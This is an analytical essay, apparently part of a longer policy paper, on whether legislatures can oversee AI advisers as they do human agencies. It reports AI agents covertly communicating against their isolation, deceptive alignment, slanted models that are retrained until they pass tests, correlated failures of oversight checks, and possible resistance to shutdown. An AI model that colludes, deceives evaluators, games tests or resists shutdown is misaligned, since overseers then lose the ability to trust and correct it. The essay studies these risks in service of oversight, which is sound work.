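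AI advisers may also be able to conspire. METR (2026) found in an August investigation that about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Hanson lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to control, so by his own criteria this ability would make AI advisers harder to control.

A developer can, however, train a model to report problems, and all of its copies will share that disposition, while no agency can train its staff to leak. Kolt notes that AI systems can also keep detailed records of their own activity automatically, so less depends on somebody's conscience. A minority member can run a copy of the majority's adviser and ask it to attack the recommendation, which few officials would agree to do. This works less well when the adviser has a slant from training, because the minority's copy has it too.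 The developer's staff may be the only people who could reveal that slant, and they don't work for the legislature.

### A company between the legislature and its adviser

An agency answers to the legislature, the president and the courts, all public bodies whose powers come from law. But an AI adviser usually answers first to the company that trained it.

Kolt observes that AI agents do not by default show their users the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents. They come from companies with commercial interests, and users may not know that a conflict of interest exists. Human agents have a legal duty of loyalty that forbids them to profit secretly from a principal's business or use the principal's confidential information for someone else. One proposal that Kolt discusses would presume an AI agent disloyal unless it could explain how its actions served the user.

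The company's influence can change without notice. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were about the same size but differed in their later training. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would move opinions only 1.6 points more. A committee that had carefully tested the first version would have received a more persuasive and less accurate adviser under the same name.

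A bias can also enter at two stages, when the developer decides what the system should recommend and when training misses that target. Suppose the committee wants a limit of 8. The developer, which has power companies among its customers, aims for a system that recommends 8.5, but training is imprecise and the finished system recommends 9. The committee can at best discover the difference of 1, not how much of it the developer intended. It needs to know this to choose a remedy, because a commercial motive calls for a different supplier or contract, while imprecise training calls for better training.

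A legislature could instead take a model with publicly available weights and train it for its own purposes, which may be affordable. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose a small open model's most convincing replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The result shows that modest resources can change a model's behaviour considerably, although persuasion is the wrong goal for a public adviser. The legislature would still inherit whatever the original developer put into the model. It would also have to decide who controls the training, since a majority party could build its own views into an adviser that the minority has to use.

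### Training as a substitute for appointment

A developer can change what a model tends to recommend, whereas a president who wants an agency to favour strict limits can only appoint somebody who has long favoured them. If the theory's main problem is that agents want something different from their principals, shaping the agent's aims looks like a far better solution than contracts and hearings. The agent would need no incentive to do what the principal wants because it would already be disposed to do it, and its copies would not become ambitious or seek jobs in the industry.

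This advantage is the best reason to think AI advisers could eventually be easier to control than officials. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models that nobody could run on people. Kolt describes one in which they built deceptive models to see whether safety training would remove the deception.

It is hard to find out what the training has produced, because an adviser's answers to test questions may not predict how it advises. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in 20 out of 20 trials. In conversation with people making the same choice, it suggested an average of £37 when it named a figure. It had adapted to the person it was advising. A committee that examined the model only in isolation would have wrongly predicted its advice.

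More worryingly, a model might behave well during evaluation but pursue different aims in use, a possibility AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment. Rost notes that methods for examining a model's internal workings can identify individual features but do not yet explain its decisions.

Repeated training against the same test can make this worse. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an adviser, 20 of them slanted, and a test that catches 16 of those 20. If the developer discards the 16, then 4 of the remaining 84 are slanted, or about 5%. If it instead retrains the 16 until they pass, and half lose the slant while the other half only get better at passing, then 12 of the 100 versions are slanted, and all 12 have passed the test. A legislature should therefore ask how many times a model failed before it passed. Political staff coach nominees for confirmation hearings too, but senators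 can read what a nominee wrote ten years earlier, when nobody was preparing for a hearing.

### Does government depend on comparable minds?

Rost argues that theories of government assume, without ever having had to say so, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens who make enough effort can follow the reasons for a law, and judges can tell whether an agency has exceeded its powers. To test what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with binding authority over a limited domain, such as verifying treaty compliance. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the failures do not depend on hostile aims.

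The analysis uses six conditions. The authority must be legitimate, accountable, correctable and limited to matters that lower levels of government cannot handle. People must be able to contest its decisions, so that it does not dominate them, and the wider system must survive if the authority fails. Four of these conditions fail in ways that better technology alone would not fix. The table lists Rost's findings alongside what seems to follow for an adviser without formal power.

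| Condition | Superintelligent authority, according to Rost | An adviser without formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Fails, because citizens cannot follow its reasons | Can hold if legislators give reasons of their own that people can follow |
| Accountability | Depends on technical progress | Legislators remain answerable, but may be unable to explain the advice |
| Correction | Depends on technical progress | Easier, since the committee can stop asking, unless it depends on the system |
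| Freedom from domination | Fails, because nobody can effectively contest its decisions | Mostly holds while members can and do reject advice |
| Limited scope | Fails, because better performance keeps attracting new tasks | At risk, since asking about a new subject needs no law |
| Resilience | Fails, because everything depends on one system | At risk if many offices use the same system |

Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problems of scope and resilience, for example through enforceable limits on the mandate or several systems that check one another. The problems of legitimacy and domination would need new political theory. For instance, it is unclear what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of a system that outperforms them at every step of the contest.

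The most useful part of the argument for legislatures is that checks can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, it must still answer to a committee that can judge its results, and politicians can still replace its leaders. With a far more capable agent, legitimacy, accountability and the power to contest decisions all depend on whether people can evaluate what the agent does, so they weaken at the same time. Suppose an audit office, a committee and a court each miss 30% of slanted recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 3% get past all three. If they miss the same ones because all three fail to understand the same thing, 30% get past.

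One objection is that Rost has fixed the result by applying standards of human understanding to a system defined as beyond it. Rost answers that the same six conditions give varied verdicts on existing institutions, from central banks to the European Commission, so the framework does not reject everything. That is a fair defence of the framework, but not a full defence of the finding on legitimacy. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to inspect a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could not follow it even with full access. Only incomprehensibility makes the failure permanent, and Rost expects it because a system limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. That need not be true, because an adviser may be superior in being able to search through a million possible policies, and the one it finds may have a two-page justification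 that people can follow.

The argument applies more directly to rulers than to advisers. A Wisconsin court made the same distinction in 2016, when it let judges use a secret risk-scoring program called COMPAS to inform a criminal sentence but not to determine it. Rost thinks this distinction can hold while the capability gap is modest, because the judge can still form an independent view. Once legislators can no longer do so, the adviser has real authority without formal authority, and the right-hand column of the table becomes more like the middle one. An adviser also lacks some of the limits that Rost gives the imagined authority. It has no written mandate or renewal date, and a committee can give it a new subject every week without a vote.

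### Present failures and later ones

Several of the assumptions fail at present levels of capability, some for reasons other than the capability gap. Fines would not deter even a mediocre AI adviser, which would also share its flaws with its copies and come from a company with its own interests. Persuasion does depend on ability, but the models in the large British experiment, all from May 2025 or earlier, were already persuasive enough to matter.

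Other failures would arise only if the adviser were much more capable than the people overseeing it. Today's systems are often opaque, but that doesn't show that their reasoning is beyond human understanding. Staff can still question most of the measures by which they judge an adviser. A system that only advises can do little to prevent its own replacement, though Kolt lists resistance to shutdown among the things that could make a more capable agent hard to dismiss. AI systems, like human agents, already find harmful options that nobody thought to forbid, but on a small scale. The harm would become catastrophic only if an agent could find far more powerful options and somebody were willing to carry them out.

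Hanson objects to putting great effort into such problems long before anyone knows the details. This is reasonable advice about the distant failures, but it does not apply to the present ones, because any committee can learn their details by testing its own adviser.

Rost calls a capability gap radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep the other checks working. Whether the gap is radical can therefore differ between tax forecasts and toxicology, even for the same adviser. A state legislature with two analysts will reach that point before Congress does. Legislatures could test for this by planting the same errors in advice sent to their auditors, their committee staff and outside reviewers. If all three groups catch fewer errors each time the adviser improves, and increasingly miss the same ones, their checks are no longer independent.
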